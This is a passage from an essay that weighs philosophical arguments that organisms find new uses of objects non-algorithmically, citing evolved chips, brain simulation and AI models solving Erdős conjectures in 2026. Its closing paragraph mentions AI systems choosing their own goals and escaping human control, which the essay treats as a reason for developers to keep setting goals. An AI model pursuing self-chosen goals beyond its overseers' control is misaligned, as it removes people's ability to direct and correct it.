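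One could reply that the 1,800 bits defined every possible circuit in advance. Jaeger mentions such chips in a footnote, saying that software can reconfigure them only within predefined limits. That is true of the settings, but someone could list them all without knowing what each one would do. Similarly, a list of every movement a robot arm can make isn't a list of the uses of an engine block.

Another reply is that the algorithm used the effect without knowing it had found anything. This distinction is fair, because the program could not have described the effect or applied it to a different task, whereas a person who discovers a new use often can. But a bacterium can't do these things either, and Roli and colleagues maintain that even bacteria must be able to exploit new opportunities in some limited sense.

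They would have a stronger case about goals, because Thompson chose the task and the scoring rule. In earlier experiments, he had scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, and evolution failed. It succeeded with a rule that rewarded very small improvements. Thompson had therefore supplied the signs of progress that the coconut robot lacked. The experiment also covers a single simple task, so it shows that such discoveries are possible but not how far this kind of search can go.

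### Would the argument rule out brains?

Brains can find new uses for things, so a computer that simulated the physics of a brain closely enough should be able to find them too. Either some algorithm can find new uses, or no computer can simulate everything that brains do. Roli and colleagues take the second view, that not everything organisms do is computable. This is a very strong claim about physics, and the difficulty of listing the uses of an engine block is weak evidence for it.

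Jaeger defends the claim by rejecting pancomputationalism, the view that every physical process is a computation. Turing's theory described what a person can calculate by following rules, and most physical processes don't involve symbols. Jaeger is probably right that a storm isn't calculating anything. But the objection about brains requires only that a computer could imitate their behaviour, and he accepts that computers can approximate physical processes.

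A simulation can lack some properties of the original, as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated calculator gives real answers. Finding a use for an engine block is like calculating in this respect, because a simulated brain that controlled a robot arm could use one to open a real coconut. The simulation wouldn't have to predict exactly what a particular person would do, since two people never think exactly the same thoughts and both can find new uses for things. Whether such a simulation is feasible to run is a practical question, which Chirimuuta's argument about the brain's material addresses.

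Both papers also appeal to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued mathematically that no formal model can capture everything a self-making system might do. Roli and colleagues compare this to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. They add that relevant unprovable statements are very rare in practice, and that people can always extend a model to cover a new behaviour but will never finish doing so. If the comparison holds, Rosen's result is only a minor obstacle to AI, because a machine that missed only very rare possibilities and extended its model whenever it met one would be general enough for almost any purpose.

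### Mathematical insight

Roli and colleagues make the same claim about mathematics. They cite Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem and compared his work to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, then moving on to the next dark room. They argue that each step into a new room is an insight, and that "the insight itself is not algorithmic". Their example is a puzzle that looks like algebra but has no simple algebraic solution. It becomes easy once the reader notices that the answers count the closed loops in the digits: 8 has two, and 6, 9 and 0 have one each.

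If a statement has a formal proof, an algorithm can find one by writing out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each is a valid proof of the statement. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of length 1,000, so this method is useless in practice, but it shows that algorithms can in principle find proofs. Jaeger himself lists intricate proofs with many steps among the tasks at which algorithms outperform people.

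AI systems began to solve well-known open problems in 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With one attempt and $300 for each conjecture, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra settled five. All 172 attempts on another 56 conjectures failed.

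One of the five problems dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best sets previously known, the largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes. Its proof constructs a sequence of matrices, or grids of numbers, from which one can build the sets. Bloom later found it more natural to think of the proof in terms of lattices, which are regular arrangements of points.

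Going from totals to matrices looks like the change of perspective that Roli and colleagues think algorithms cannot make. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine known ideas, and that experts may need time to recognise which ideas are new.

On 6 October, OpenAI published an unreleased model's work on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of them. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it failed on roughly nine in ten. Within days, three proofs were withdrawn and 14 others needed repairs. About 42% came with complete Lean proofs, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures as solved, many of them by this release,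 though the list also includes any solutions found by people.

The mathematician Roman Sauer describes something close to a new use for an old tool. His technique replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that the technique appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer had already used it in unexpected settings, and this was his first reaction, so it's too early to say how original these uses are.

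Earlier claims are a reason for caution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing solutions in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom's set is better evidence because nobody knew of a solution to any of its problems when he chose them.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that finding a difficult proof requires something non-algorithmic. If Roli and colleagues replied that the models had no insight and merely produced what a mathematician would have needed insight to find, they would be conceding that insight isn't necessary for the discoveries they used to illustrate it. But formal mathematics is a small world in Jaeger's sense, with fixed symbols and an automatic check for every proof. Success there is much weaker evidence that an algorithm can find new uses for physical objects,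 where a wrong idea may be harder to recognise.

### What is left of the argument

The premise that nobody can list all of an object's uses in advance is very plausible, so a program that relies on facts typed in by engineers will miss most of them. To find new uses, a system has to test its ideas against something that can prove them wrong, such as a real chip, a proof checker or a coconut it is trying to crack.

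It is also unclear where an algorithm's goals would come from. People posed the open problems that AI solved in 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding them is often the harder part of research. In a lecture reported in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. An engine block has countless uses that nobody needs, and for now AI systems depend on people to tell them which uses are worth finding.

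It is less clear that a goal has to come from within. People got hunger and curiosity from natural selection and learned many of their ambitions from others, but these are still their own goals. Jaeger could answer that an organism has to keep working to remain the thing that has those goals. A model's weights can sit on a disk for ten years and then run exactly as before. This difference may explain why nothing is good or bad for a model in the way that food is good and poison is bad for a bacterium.

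However, a system can look for ways to reach a goal that someone else chose. A hard corner is useful to a robot that has to open a coconut, whoever gave it the task. Roli and colleagues can define affordances so that only living things have them, but then algorithms by definition can't exploit them, and the claim that they can't can no longer be used to predict whether the robot will open the coconut. An AI system's actions also depend on its weights and saved notes, which are products of its past, and not only on its present input.

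Autopoiesis isn't enough for general intelligence, since bacteria have it, and neither paper shows that it is necessary. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-making, and that researchers have long been able to produce patterns that copy themselves on a simulated grid. He doubts that such a program would be a true agent, partly because it would still depend on hardware it hadn't made. But a patient with an artificial heart also depends on hardware they didn't make, and can still think of a new use for a spoon. Jaeger could correctly reply that the patient's brain cells still make and repair themselves, but that doesn't explain what this contributes to thinking of the new use.

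Roli and colleagues say that an AI system able to choose its own goals would by definition not share human interests, and that people might not be able to control it. The first claim doesn't follow, because such a system could choose goals that people share. But nobody could rely on it to do so, which gives developers a good reason to keep setting goals for AI systems.
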